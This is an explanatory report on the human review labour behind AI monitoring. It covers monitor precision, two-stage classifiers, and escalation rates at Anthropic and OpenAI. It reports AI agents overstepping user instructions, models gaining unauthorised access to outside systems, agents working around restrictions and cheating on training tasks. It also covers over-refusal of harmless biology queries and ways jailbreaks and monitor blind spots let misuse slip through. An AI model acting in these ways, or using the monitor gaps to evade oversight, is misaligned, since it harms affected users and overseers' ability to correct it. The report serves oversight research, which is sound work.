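# How much human review labour AI monitoring systems require

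## What work is left for people when software monitors an AI system?

AI monitoring means checking how an AI system behaves after its release, while people are using it. A company that runs a popular chatbot or an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by running commands and operating other software) handles far more traffic than its staff could read. It therefore uses other software, usually another AI model, to do most of the reading and pass a small share of cases to people. Human review labour is the time people spend on those cases and on maintaining the monitoring software.

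*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "monitoring" to mean almost any measurement of a system in working use, from the state of its servers to its effects on human flourishing. Human reviewers do a narrower job, which is to read what the system did and decide whether it went wrong. The institute held workshops in 2025 with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Among other obstacles, participants said that human checking struggles to keep up when a company rolls a system out quickly, that reviewers cost money, and that qualified ones are hard to hire and train.

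### One interaction, from log to action

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The request, the agent's steps and the command together make up one interaction, which is a unit of an AI system's work that someone can review. An interaction can be a single chat or the full record of a task.

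People can review an interaction only if there is a record of it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one internal setting turned off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous requests on the platforms where outside workers give feedback on Anthropic's models. Roughly 50,000 people had access without these safeguards and generated around 133 million exchanges, and no suspicious exchanges reached a reviewer.

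In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) give the example of a bank whose AI agents sign up new clients. Storing and processing a log of every reasoning step and every call to another program would be impractically expensive, and other companies hold some of the data. Srikumar and Nguyen advise logging in more detail where the stakes are higher. Monitors also differ in coverage, the share of interactions they read. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), coverage in Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal traffic ranges from 100% down to 0.02%.

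Next, a monitor, which is software and usually an AI model, reads the record and flags interactions that look wrong. The first pass has to use little computing power because it runs on so much traffic. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one set of safety filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and saving the heavier analysis for the small share that looked risky.

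Some monitors also check for patterns across interactions. In Microsoft's system for business customers of its Azure OpenAI service, one set of models sorts prompts and answers into categories of harm and grades their severity. Other software looks for patterns in each customer's usage, such as repeated attempts to bypass the model's safety rules. A reviewer may therefore have to judge a customer's history, which takes longer than judging one chat.

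A second automated check of the actions flagged by the first can greatly reduce false alarms. Anthropic tested its two-stage check on 10,000 real actions by its employees' coding agents. The fast first stage, which answers only yes or no, wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless actions. When a slower second stage reasoned about each flag, the figure fell to 0.4%. At those rates, a million harmless actions would produce 4,000 false alarms instead of 85,000.

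The second stage also discarded some correct flags. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the full pipeline missed 17%. With so few cases, the full pipeline's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. An increase is expected, because a filter that spares reviewers most false alarms will usually discard a few correct flags too.

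People get involved only at this stage, and often not even then. By default, Microsoft has an AI model review a sample of the suspect traffic. An employee takes over when the automated review doesn't reach a set level of confidence in a complicated case, or when it is unavailable. The employee works from a secured computer and needs a manager's approval for each access, so part of the time goes to procedure. Reviewers for services in the European Economic Area must also be located there, which makes it harder to use one worldwide pool of staff.

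In the case of the deleted branches, the reviewer would have to decide what the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its classifier had identified the dangerous action but was wrong about whether the user had consented to it. Some cases also require professional knowledge. A reviewer at the bank might have to decide whether an agent's judgement about a client was defensible or discriminatory.

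The last step is acting on confirmed abuse. Microsoft emails the customer. Except in severe or recurring cases, the customer usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access, so someone has to read the explanations.

### The basic terms, on one day's traffic

The remaining terms are easiest to learn with numbers, so the examples below use a hypothetical service that handles a million interactions a day. All of its figures are illustrative.

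Suppose that 100 of the million interactions contain a serious error, so the base rate (the share of interactions with such an error) is 0.01%. After both automated checks, 1,000 flags remain, and 80 of them mark real errors. The monitor's recall (the share of real errors it flags) is therefore 80%, but its precision (the share of flags that mark real errors) is only 8%. The other 920 flags mark harmless interactions, which makes the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless interactions flagged) about 0.09%. Most flags are still false because harmless interactions outnumber errors by about ten thousand to one.

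If people review all 1,000 flags, the escalation rate (the share of all interactions that reach a person) is 0.1%. Review time is how many minutes a person needs to judge one case properly. At six minutes per case, reviewing the day's flags takes 100 hours.

### The work that flags do not show

The monitor in this example missed 20 errors, and reviewing its flags will not find them. To find out what was missed, people have to read an audit sample, which is a selection of interactions that no monitor flagged. Anthropic's older statement *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* lists this among the reasons for queueing cases for people, along with decisions on edge cases.

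Testing a monitor also takes labelled examples, and real ones are scarce. Anthropic had only those 52 overstepping actions because an agent had to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone had to capture and label it. For another test, the company could generate 1,000 artificial data thefts. The pipeline missed 5.7% of these, about a third of its miss rate on the real actions, so testing on artificial cases alone would have made the monitor look much better.

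Appeals against bans can also create work for people. Anthropic's Transparency Hub reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for January to June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). For the previous half-year, it reports 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans (Anthropic, 2026). About 3.5% of banned accounts led to an appeal in both periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to nearly 11%. If a person spent ten minutes on each of the 398,000 appeals, the work would take about 66,000 hours, or more than 60 people working full time for the half-year. The ten minutes is an invented figure, and software may well settle many of the appeals.

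Incident investigations require experts and arise irregularly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models, during security tests, had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find them, but missed a set in which a fourth incident was found in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts with software and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. At six minutes each, people would have needed 920,000 hours, or around 500 working years, to review those 9.2 million. The wider search found no other incident as serious, but staff still had to study the known ones closely. For the first three, they re-ran models from chosen points with altered evidence, questioned them, and examined their internal activity. They had not yet studied the fourth in the same depth when Anthropic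 published its findings. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed to conduct its own investigation, initially for eight weeks.

Finally, people have to write the rules and keep them current. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team that drafts the usage policy, tests it with outside specialists in fields such as terrorism and child safety, and studies misuse that its detection systems might have missed. A company has to do this work however many flags it receives.

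### Approval before an action, review after it

In the arrangements described so far, a person reviews a case after the system has acted. Under prior approval, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts, so the review work grows with the number of actions it proposes, including harmless ones. Later review can concentrate on flagged cases and samples, and it can wait until a reviewer is free, but it comes too late to prevent an action such as deleting branches.

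Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default for approval before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers could have to make dozens or hundreds of these decisions every day, and users approved 97% of the prompts. If a developer answers 100 prompts a day and spends ten seconds on each, the work takes about 17 minutes. Across 10,000 developers, that is nearly 2,800 hours a day. This time doesn't appear in the AI company's staffing figures because its customers do the work.

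The approvals also added little safety. Anthropic had an outside firm insert one clearly dangerous command into the approval prompts shown to 1,053 paid testers, who caught it 13.6% of the time. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has an interest in this result. The testers also had little of their own to lose in a test environment, so developers guarding their own projects may do better.

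Users were already moving away from approving each step. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* also describes a shift from checking every action to stepping in when something looks unusual.

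Software can also approve actions itself and call a person only when it gets stuck. Under Claude Code's newer default, a blocked agent first looks for a safer route. The user hears about it after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, or when Claude asks for permission. A false alarm therefore usually leads the agent to make one more attempt, with no work for the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

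Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes three criteria for deciding which actions to check before or while they happen: how much harm a failure would do, whether anyone could undo it, and how much freedom the agent has in choosing tools and using memory. By these criteria, a payment or a deletion needs such a check more than a draft biography does. Anthropic drew a similar lesson from its July incidents. It had mostly run automated reviews on a sample of test transcripts after the tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the replacement, a classifier that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and immediately alerts a human, who must be on duty for the alert to be useful.

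### Adding up the hours

All of this fits into one piece of bookkeeping:

hours = (interactions × escalation rate × review time) + (audited cases × audit time) + incident work + fixed upkeep

Labelling and rule-writing count as upkeep. Appeals are like escalated cases because someone has to judge each one, though the example here leaves them out. When people must approve an AI system's actions in advance, each approval prompt is also an escalation, with a review time of a few seconds.

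For the service with a million interactions a day, escalated cases take 1,000,000 × 0.1% × 6 minutes, or 100 hours a day. If people also audit 200 unflagged interactions a day at six minutes each, that adds 20 hours. Assuming incident work averages 10 hours a day and upkeep takes 40, the equivalent of five full-time staff, the total is 170 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour days. The table shows the hours needed at other volumes if everything else stays the same.

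| Interactions a day | Escalated cases (hours) | Audits, incidents and upkeep (hours) | Total (hours) | Share from escalated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 70 | 71 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 70 | 170 | 59% |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 70 | 1,070 | 93% |

A small service spends nearly all its human review time on work that depends little on traffic. Above 700,000 interactions a day, escalated cases take up most of the hours. This estimate assumes that audit and incident work stay constant as traffic grows. The assumption is reasonable for audits, because the size of an audit sample depends mainly on how precisely the operator wants to know what the monitor misses. It is more doubtful for incident work, but even if that grew tenfold along with traffic, escalated cases would still make up 86% of the hours at ten million interactions a day.

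Anthropic ran into this kind of growth in spring 2026 in a related task, checking the practice environments in which it trains its models. Software flagged environments that a model could pass by cheating, and a person had to rule on every flag. The company was building environments faster than it could vet them, and it reports that flaws began to appear faster than it could filter or fix them. In April it froze changes for roughly a month and rebuilt the review process. It also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

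To clear such a backlog, a company must either hire more reviewers or lower its escalation rate. If the service in the example cut its rate from 0.1% to 0.01% while traffic grew tenfold, its escalated cases would still take 100 hours a day. The remaining 70 hours would not shrink, and a company that relied more on its monitor would have good reason to audit it more.

Customer support is a useful guide to how far such savings go in practice. Support departments have long tracked the cost of each contact and how many contacts never reach a person (known as deflection). These measures are closely related to the review time and escalation rate in the equation.

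## How do the rarity and cost of errors set the amount of review?

At a busy service, most of the review hours depend on the escalation rate. That rate depends on how rare errors are, how often the monitor raises false alarms, and how much a missed error costs compared with a review. From here on, errors at the example service are rarer than before, with 10 harmful interactions per million each day, a base rate of 0.001%. A single monitor checks every interaction, with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. These figures are also illustrative.

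### Why most flags are false

On an average day the monitor flags 9 of the 10 harmful interactions. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, or about 1,000. Only 9 of the 1,009 flags are correct, so precision is 0.9%. At six minutes a case, reviewers spend about 101 hours a day on the flags, or roughly 11 hours for each harmful interaction they find.

The general formula is:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ [(base rate × recall) + ((1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)]

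The numerator is the share of traffic that is both harmful and flagged. The denominator adds the share that is harmless and flagged, which makes up nearly all of it when errors are this rare. Better recall therefore hardly changes precision. A monitor that caught all 10 errors would reach 1% precision, while a tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate would raise precision to 8%. For half of its flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 9 harmless interactions in a million.

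The table applies the formula to the same monitor at other base rates.

| Share of interactions that are harmful | Real flags a day | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Between the last two rows, the number of harmful interactions falls by 90%, but total flags fall only from 1,090 to 1,009. Once errors are rare, reviewers' hours depend almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, so making the AI system safer saves them very little time.

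The first row resembles a test set in which half of the examples are harmful. Even if 99.9% of a monitor's flags are correct on such a test, about 99% of its flags could be wrong in deployment. *SITO* (2026), a study of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and mixed Ukrainian and Russian, makes this point and reports precision at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Even the 1% rate is a thousand times the base rate in the example.

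For the same reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall. It compares monitors by recall at a fixed limit on false alarms, because an operator can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small share of harmless traffic. The paper's limit is 10%, which would allow 100,000 false flags a day at the example service.

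The choice of measure can change which monitor looks best. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a model that screens conversations for harmful content. When the researchers let each model flag at most 5% of safe items, the Iris model caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses, while the next best models caught about 66% of each. A DeepSeek model had almost the same F1 score on requests as the Iris model (88.5% against 88.8%), but caught only 46.6% of the harmful ones at that limit. A 5% false-alarm rate would give the example service 50,000 false flags a day. The rate on ordinary traffic may be much lower, because safety tests often include harmless items that look suspicious, but the 0.1% assumed here is demanding.

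### Adding a second check

Suppose a second monitor examines only the flags from the first. It keeps 95% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones, which leaves 8.55 real flags and 20 false ones on an average day. Reviewers then receive about 29 cases a day, 30% of them real, and spend less than 3 hours on them instead of 101. But recall falls from 90% to 85.5%, so the service misses about one more harmful interaction every two days.

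These assumptions are somewhat optimistic. In Anthropic's tests of the two-stage check in Claude Code, the second stage kept about 5% of the false flags, 89% of the correct flags on real actions, and 96% of those on artificial data thefts. At the 5% and 89% rates, the example's second monitor would leave about 58 cases a day, 14% of them real. Reviewing them would take twice as long as in the example, but still under 6 hours a day.

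The calculation is also wrong if the two monitors make the same mistakes, because the 2% has to hold for the harmless interactions that the first monitor flagged. If both monitors react to chemical vocabulary, for example, the second might flag very little ordinary traffic but still flag most of the chemistry homework that the first did. If the second monitor kept half of the false flags, people would spend 51 hours a day reviewing 509 cases. If it kept all of them, it would save no time.

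A harmful interaction that the first monitor misses never reaches the second. To catch more errors, the service could run both monitors on all traffic and escalate anything that either one flags, but this would help less if the monitors shared blind spots. If the first missed 10% of errors and the second 5%, and their misses were unrelated, together they would miss only 0.5%, or one harmful interaction every 20 days. If the first also missed everything the second did, they would miss 5%, or one every two days. Escalating anything that either monitor flags would also send people the false alarms of both.

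A lightweight first check can make monitoring worse if it can't tell suspicious cases from ordinary ones. *WebOverlay* (2026) describes testing one in front of a model that detects overlays, such as pop-ups, on web pages. On 2,364 pages, a lenient setting lost no overlays but passed on 98.9% of the pages, so it saved almost nothing. A setting that halved the number of pages sent to the main model lost about a third of the overlays. The researchers recommend running the main model on every page where a missed overlay matters, and using the first check only to limit costs at peak load.

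### Anthropic's filters against weapons requests

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are safety filters that use two-stage filtering at scale. Their computing overhead fell from 23.7% to an estimated 1%. They block jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

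The first version judged prompts and answers separately, so attackers could split a request into innocent-looking pieces or have the model answer in code. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic fixed this and then reduced the computing power needed. Anthropic first replaced the separate filters with one that reads each answer together with its prompt. This filter was harder to fool but used 50% more computing power than the old pair.

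They then put a smaller classifier, about a third of the size, in front of it, which passed on roughly 10% of traffic to the larger one. Total computation fell by a factor of 5.4. A newer, more efficient second-stage model accounts for a factor of three, so the filtering itself roughly halved the computation. The small classifier still had to process all the traffic, so it used about 77% of the remaining computation.

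The next step was to replace this first stage with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the protected model already computes while writing an answer, so it takes almost no extra compute. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. The combination works well partly because the errors of a probe and a separate classifier are more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers.

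In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic compares this with the original system's 0.38%, but the paper's side-by-side figures show a smaller change. In those figures, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic and the two-stage system without a probe refused 0.036%. Adding the probe greatly reduced the compute the system needed but slightly increased refusals.

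The system with a probe also seems to be harder to break. Paid attackers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.009 for the two-stage system without a probe and 0.019 for the older design. The first two rates are based on one and five weaknesses, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

These figures show how much reading the second stage can save people. At the example service, a 5.5% pass rate would send 55,000 interactions a day to the second stage. People would need 5,500 hours to review them at six minutes each. A final flag rate of 0.05% would leave 500 cases, or 50 hours of review. If only 10 interactions a day were harmful, at least 490 of those 500 cases would be false alarms. Anthropic's filters refuse such requests automatically, so users bear most of the burden of these false alarms.

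*Exstill* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly limits the use of its slower reasoning monitor by using small, fast classifiers to select the content it assesses. OpenAI also monitors all work in which its Astra model uses tools for customers, looking for behaviour that departs from what people intended, and acknowledges that this takes significant computing power.

### When a review is worth its cost

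Each review has a cost, and most reviews find nothing. A review pays for itself on average if:

chance of error × chance that the reviewer stops the harm × loss > cost of the review

Suppose each six-minute review costs $30, a high price that could cover specialist pay, supervision, secure facilities and the time reviewers spend waiting for cases. Assume for now that reviewers stop every harmful case they see. A flag from the first monitor has a 0.9% chance of being real, so on average reviewing it saves money if an error would cost more than about $3,400. After the second check, the chance rises to 30% and the break-even cost falls to $100.

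The same rule applies to the second check, which removes about 980 flags a day and so saves about $29,400 a day in reviews. It also discards 0.45 real detections a day, so it saves about $65,000 for each detection lost. The second check is therefore worth using unless a missed case costs more than that on average. Its computing costs barely change this result, because even a dollar per flag would come to only about $1,000 a day.

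| Group of interactions | Number a day | Chance that one is harmful | Loss above which reviewing all of them pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by both checks | 29 | 30% | $100 |
| Discarded by the second check | 980 | 0.05% | $65,000 |
| Never flagged | 999,000 | 0.0001% | $30 million |

The thresholds rise and fall with the price of a review. If a review costs $5 instead of $30, it is worth having people read the discarded flags when a missed case costs more than about $11,000. Cheaper reviews can therefore justify more reviewing, which partly offsets the saving.

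The thresholds are higher if reviewers stop only some of the harm. If they stopped 80% of the real cases they saw, the second check would lose only 0.36 useful detections a day, and its break-even loss would rise to about $82,000. Reviewers can make mistakes, and flags can arrive too late. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups on agents that attackers had steered into harmful tasks. They counted a flag as timely only if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attacker's goal. When the attack came from an instruction hidden in an email or web page, that window was typically two messages long. When a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, the window was longer, but all the monitors did poorly at flagging within it.

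Losses also differ between uses of the same AI system. Srikumar and Nguyen contrast an agent that summarises meeting notes with one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. A discriminatory loan decision could easily cost more than $3,400, but a wrong summary rarely will, so people should seldom read the first monitor's flags on the summarising agent. They complain that companies currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than risk.

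Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a similar break-even point in minutes instead of dollars. In his model, a worker checks a draft from an AI system. Finding an error takes five minutes on average if there is one, repairing it takes ten, and an error that slips through costs someone 600 minutes later. Finding it therefore saves 590 minutes. The first minute of checking has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding an error that is there, so it pays only if:

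chance of error × 590 ÷ 5 > 1

The break-even error rate is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. The first monitor's flags, at 0.9%, would only just be worth opening.

The model also implies that a worker who knows the error rate and checks for the ideal length of time lets errors through at a rate of 0.85%, however far above that level the AI system's own error rate is. A more accurate AI system shortens the checking, but the finished work doesn't improve until the system's error rate falls below 0.85%. Each tenfold fall in the error rate saves only about 12 minutes of checking per task, so going from 10% to 1% saves no more time than going from 100% to 10%.

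The rule requires a good estimate of the error rate, and underestimating it is worse than overestimating it. In Lijo's example, a worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of their own time per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once others have dealt with the extra errors. Overestimating the rate by the same factor loses about 7 minutes. Lijo tested part of this with an AI model that checked briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. When he told it the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it errors were ten times rarer, it checked seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The experiment tested one AI model that had explicit instructions about costs, so people may react differently.

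### Very large and irreversible losses

The break-even rule uses the average loss, which a company usually estimates from past cases. That estimate can be badly wrong when a few cases account for most of the harm. Suppose that almost every missed case at the example service costs $1,000, but one in 100,000 costs $10 billion. The average loss is then about $101,000, so the second check loses more money than it saves. However, the check discards only about 164 real detections a year, so the service would expect one such disaster in roughly 600 years. Its records would almost certainly show an average loss of $1,000, which would wrongly suggest that the second check saves money overall.

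A better estimate of the risk may not settle the question. If one missed case in 200,000 led to disaster, the average loss per missed case would be about $51,000, and the second check would be worth its cost after all. No company could tell from its own experience which of the two rates was correct. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so much of a $10 billion loss would fall on other people and be left out of the company's calculation.

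Reviewing an action after it has caused irreversible harm has almost no value beyond what the company learns for next time, because the review can't undo the harm. The money is better spent on preventing such actions or checking them beforehand.

Anthropic designed the automated check in Claude Code never to approve sending code or secrets to outside destinations. To send them, a user has to run the command personally or leave the automatic mode. Anthropic also grades the harm in past sessions from 0 to 10, based partly on whether it could be reversed. Overwriting a temporary file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Reviewers could use a scale like this to focus on the worst cases without having to put a dollar value on each.

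Anthropic went further with Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model instead. It expected many false alarms and knew they would frustrate biologists, but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company had cut biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could also help someone do harm. Blocking a whole subject takes little review labour, but it burdens legitimate users, perhaps so much that a company has to spend more on telling harmless queries from dangerous ones.

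### Choosing cases for people in practice

Researchers use the term "deferral" for passing a case from software to a person. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested a version of the break-even rule. Their software uses weather and river data to predict whether the Columbia River, in the north-western United States, will be warmer than 18°C on a given day. Water that warm can harm migrating salmon. An expert review costs one unit, a false alarm three, and a missed warm day 100. The rule therefore sends a "safe" prediction to the expert if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a "warm" prediction only if that chance is above 33%.

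As the researchers raised the cost of a miss from 1 to 500, the share of days sent to the expert rose from 1.7% to 44.0%. When a miss cost 5, adding reviews raised the total cost from 0.268 units a day for the software alone to 0.275. Reviews lowered the total cost by 19.2% when a miss cost 10, and by 78.4% when it cost 100.

But most of that last saving didn't require human review. The baseline was software that treated misses and false alarms as equally bad. When the researchers made the software quicker to predict a warm day, the cost fell to 0.596 units a day with no reviews. Their deferral system cost only slightly less, 0.567 units, and sent 44% of days to the expert. A simpler rule based on the software's own confidence did better than both, at 0.416 units with 31% of days reviewed. It beat the deferral system even though that system was slightly better at ranking which predictions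 were likely to be wrong.

These results assume a reviewer who is always right. In simulations with less reliable reviewers, deferral made the final decisions less accurate once the reviewer was right less than about 93% of the time, because the software's own predictions were right on 93% of the days it sent for review. The researchers also tried the system at ten other river stations, where it detected unfamiliar conditions and sent every day to the expert. That was often the cheapest option, since the software's predictions at those stations were wrong between 34% and 83% of the time. An operator who moves a monitor to a new product could likewise face far more review at first.

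The percentages don't carry over to AI monitoring. More than half of the days in the test were warm, and the software was wrong on about 7% of them, whereas the example service has one harmful interaction in 100,000. The costs were also illustrative. The effect of low-harm false alarms does carry over, because software can be more cautious wherever an unnecessary block does little damage.

When the number of reviewers is fixed, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Is Not Review Value* that the chance of error alone should not decide which cases are reviewed first. They rank cases by multiplying that chance by how easily a reviewer could correct the error and by how serious it is, then dividing by the cost of the review. They tested this on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, with enough capacity to review 20% of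 them.

Sorting by risk and sorting by the value of a review found almost the same number of wrong answers. Sorting by risk left 60.5% of them unreviewed, and sorting by value left 60.0%, the lowest possible figure. But sorting by value, which also took into account how easy errors were to correct, gave reviewers about 102 correctable errors, compared with about 43 when sorting by risk. This reduced the share of wrong answers left uncorrected from 88.1% to 71.6%.

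The new order put easy corrections ahead of serious errors. Reviewers saw nearly all of the altered numbers but none of the answers that overstated how far a finding applied. The share of errors left unreviewed, weighted by seriousness, rose from 54.9% to 66.8%. The researchers chose the scores for seriousness and ease of correction themselves, and the new order's advantage disappeared when they raised the inputs to the ease-of-correction scores by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. An operator using this method for AI monitoring would need to measure which errors its reviewers can correct, and to reserve some of their time for severe cases that are hard to resolve.

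## How many cases reach human reviewers at AI companies?

According to figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic, staff at each company read about seven cases a day from software that monitors the company's own AI agents. The figures cover agents that employees use for work such as coding, not customers' conversations. Customer use can produce far more cases. The appeals against account bans that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026 averaged about 2,200 a day, although software may settle many of them.

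The research organisation GovAI wrote in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that it knew of no other developer that had published anything about such monitoring. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, still took its figures on human review from the same two companies.

### OpenAI's 1,000 alerts

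*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that OpenAI had run for five months by March 2026. When a coding agent finishes a session, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the whole record, including the agent's reasoning and the commands it ran. Within 30 minutes of the end of the session, the monitor assigns a category and a severity level and alerts staff to suspicious cases. Staff may not look at a case until later.

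Over the five months, the monitor read tens of millions of interactions. About 1,000 of them, or just under seven a day, triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues a hidden plan.

Many of the 1,000 alerts came from OpenAI staff who had provoked misbehaviour to test the agents, so the number of genuine cases was lower, perhaps much lower. These tests still take up reviewers' time if the reviewers don't know that an alert is a test.

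Some alerts also led to work beyond the review itself, and a count of alerts doesn't include those hours. In one case, OpenAI concluded that the wording of an agent's standing instructions had encouraged it to work around a restriction. Staff rewrote the instructions, which made similar incidents less common but didn't end them.

### Anthropic's 50 cases a week

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report* in the newsletter thezvi, describes two monitors that read agents' work after the fact. One reads only what the model wrote. The other also reads the prompts, and it receives everything the first one flags. Both read a much larger share of some kinds of traffic than of others, as the table shows. The last column gives the total number of interactions for every one the monitor reads.

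| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read | Interactions per one read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | 100% | 1 |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 20 |
| Actions with possible real effects, from the most common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% | 4 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 500 |
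| All other traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently | 5,000 |

Anthropic excludes some non-coding use from this monitoring, though it logs most of that use. According to ai.rud.is, about half of the text that passes through agent software reaches the monitor that also reads prompts.

The monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, according to figures from Anthropic that Pistillo and colleagues cite. A second stage filters out common kinds of false alarm, and a summarising tool picks out the most worrying actions. Researchers who specialise in controlling AI systems then read about 50 cases a week, or about one flag in 2,000, and pass on any that need more attention.

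The filter seems to account for only part of this reduction. It cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, according to thezvi. If nearly all of the 100,000 flags are false, around 540 would remain each week, about ten times as many as people read. The summarising tool may remove the rest for good reasons, in which case 50 a week reflects how much suspicious behaviour the software finds. But if the researchers just read as many cases as they have time for, the number depends on the size of the team and could stay at 50 however much the traffic grew.

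Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes how staff decide what to do about strange behaviour they find. The company was more likely to set up a well-staffed team for a major problem, such as models cheating on their training tasks, and less likely to investigate failures that were rare and had no clear path to catastrophe. It had not evaluated how well these investigations would catch a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. It expected them to catch blatant cases but thought they might miss subtle ones. The figure of 50 a week covers only reading cases, not investigating them.

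### The two companies on one scale

Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic flags one or two in every thousand transcripts. At 100,000 flags a week, that implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. OpenAI's "tens of millions" could mean 10 to 100 million over five months. The table compares both companies with the example service as it stood before its second check.

| | OpenAI, to March 2026 | Anthropic, summer 2026 | Example service |
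|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions a day | 66,000 to 660,000 | 7 to 14 million | 1 million |
| Cases people read a day | just under 7 | about 7 | about 1,000 |
| Escalation rate | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.00005% to 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| Review time per million interactions, at six minutes a case | 1 to 10 hours | 3 to 6 minutes | 100 hours |

With its second check, the example service sends 29 cases per million interactions to human reviewers, which is within OpenAI's range. Anthropic's rate is at most a tenth of OpenAI's.

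Anthropic's traffic appears to be between 10 and 200 times as large as OpenAI's, yet people read the same number of cases at both companies. Part of the gap in traffic may arise because OpenAI counts sessions with a coding agent, while Anthropic may count each helper agent's log as a separate transcript. The figures also come from different dates, and companies' use of agents grew quickly in 2026. Anthropic's 100,000 flags and 50 reviews come from different documents, so they may not cover the same weeks.

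Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying it had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026. That adds up to about 5 million agent-hours a week, so people read one case for roughly every 100,000 agent-hours.

Pistillo and colleagues see these low rates as part of a wider handover, in which companies delegate the work, its review and eventually the decisions to AI agents. They expect the pressure to delegate to continue because people slow the process down. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. The researchers fear that a misaligned agent could go unnoticed and influence the training of its successors.

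A low escalation rate can also have harmless causes. Serious misbehaviour may be very rare, in which case even a good monitor would escalate little. OpenAI also argues that showing reviewers only the suspicious interactions keeps the rest private. Outsiders can't tell from the rate alone which explanation is right, because they would also need to know how much the monitors miss.

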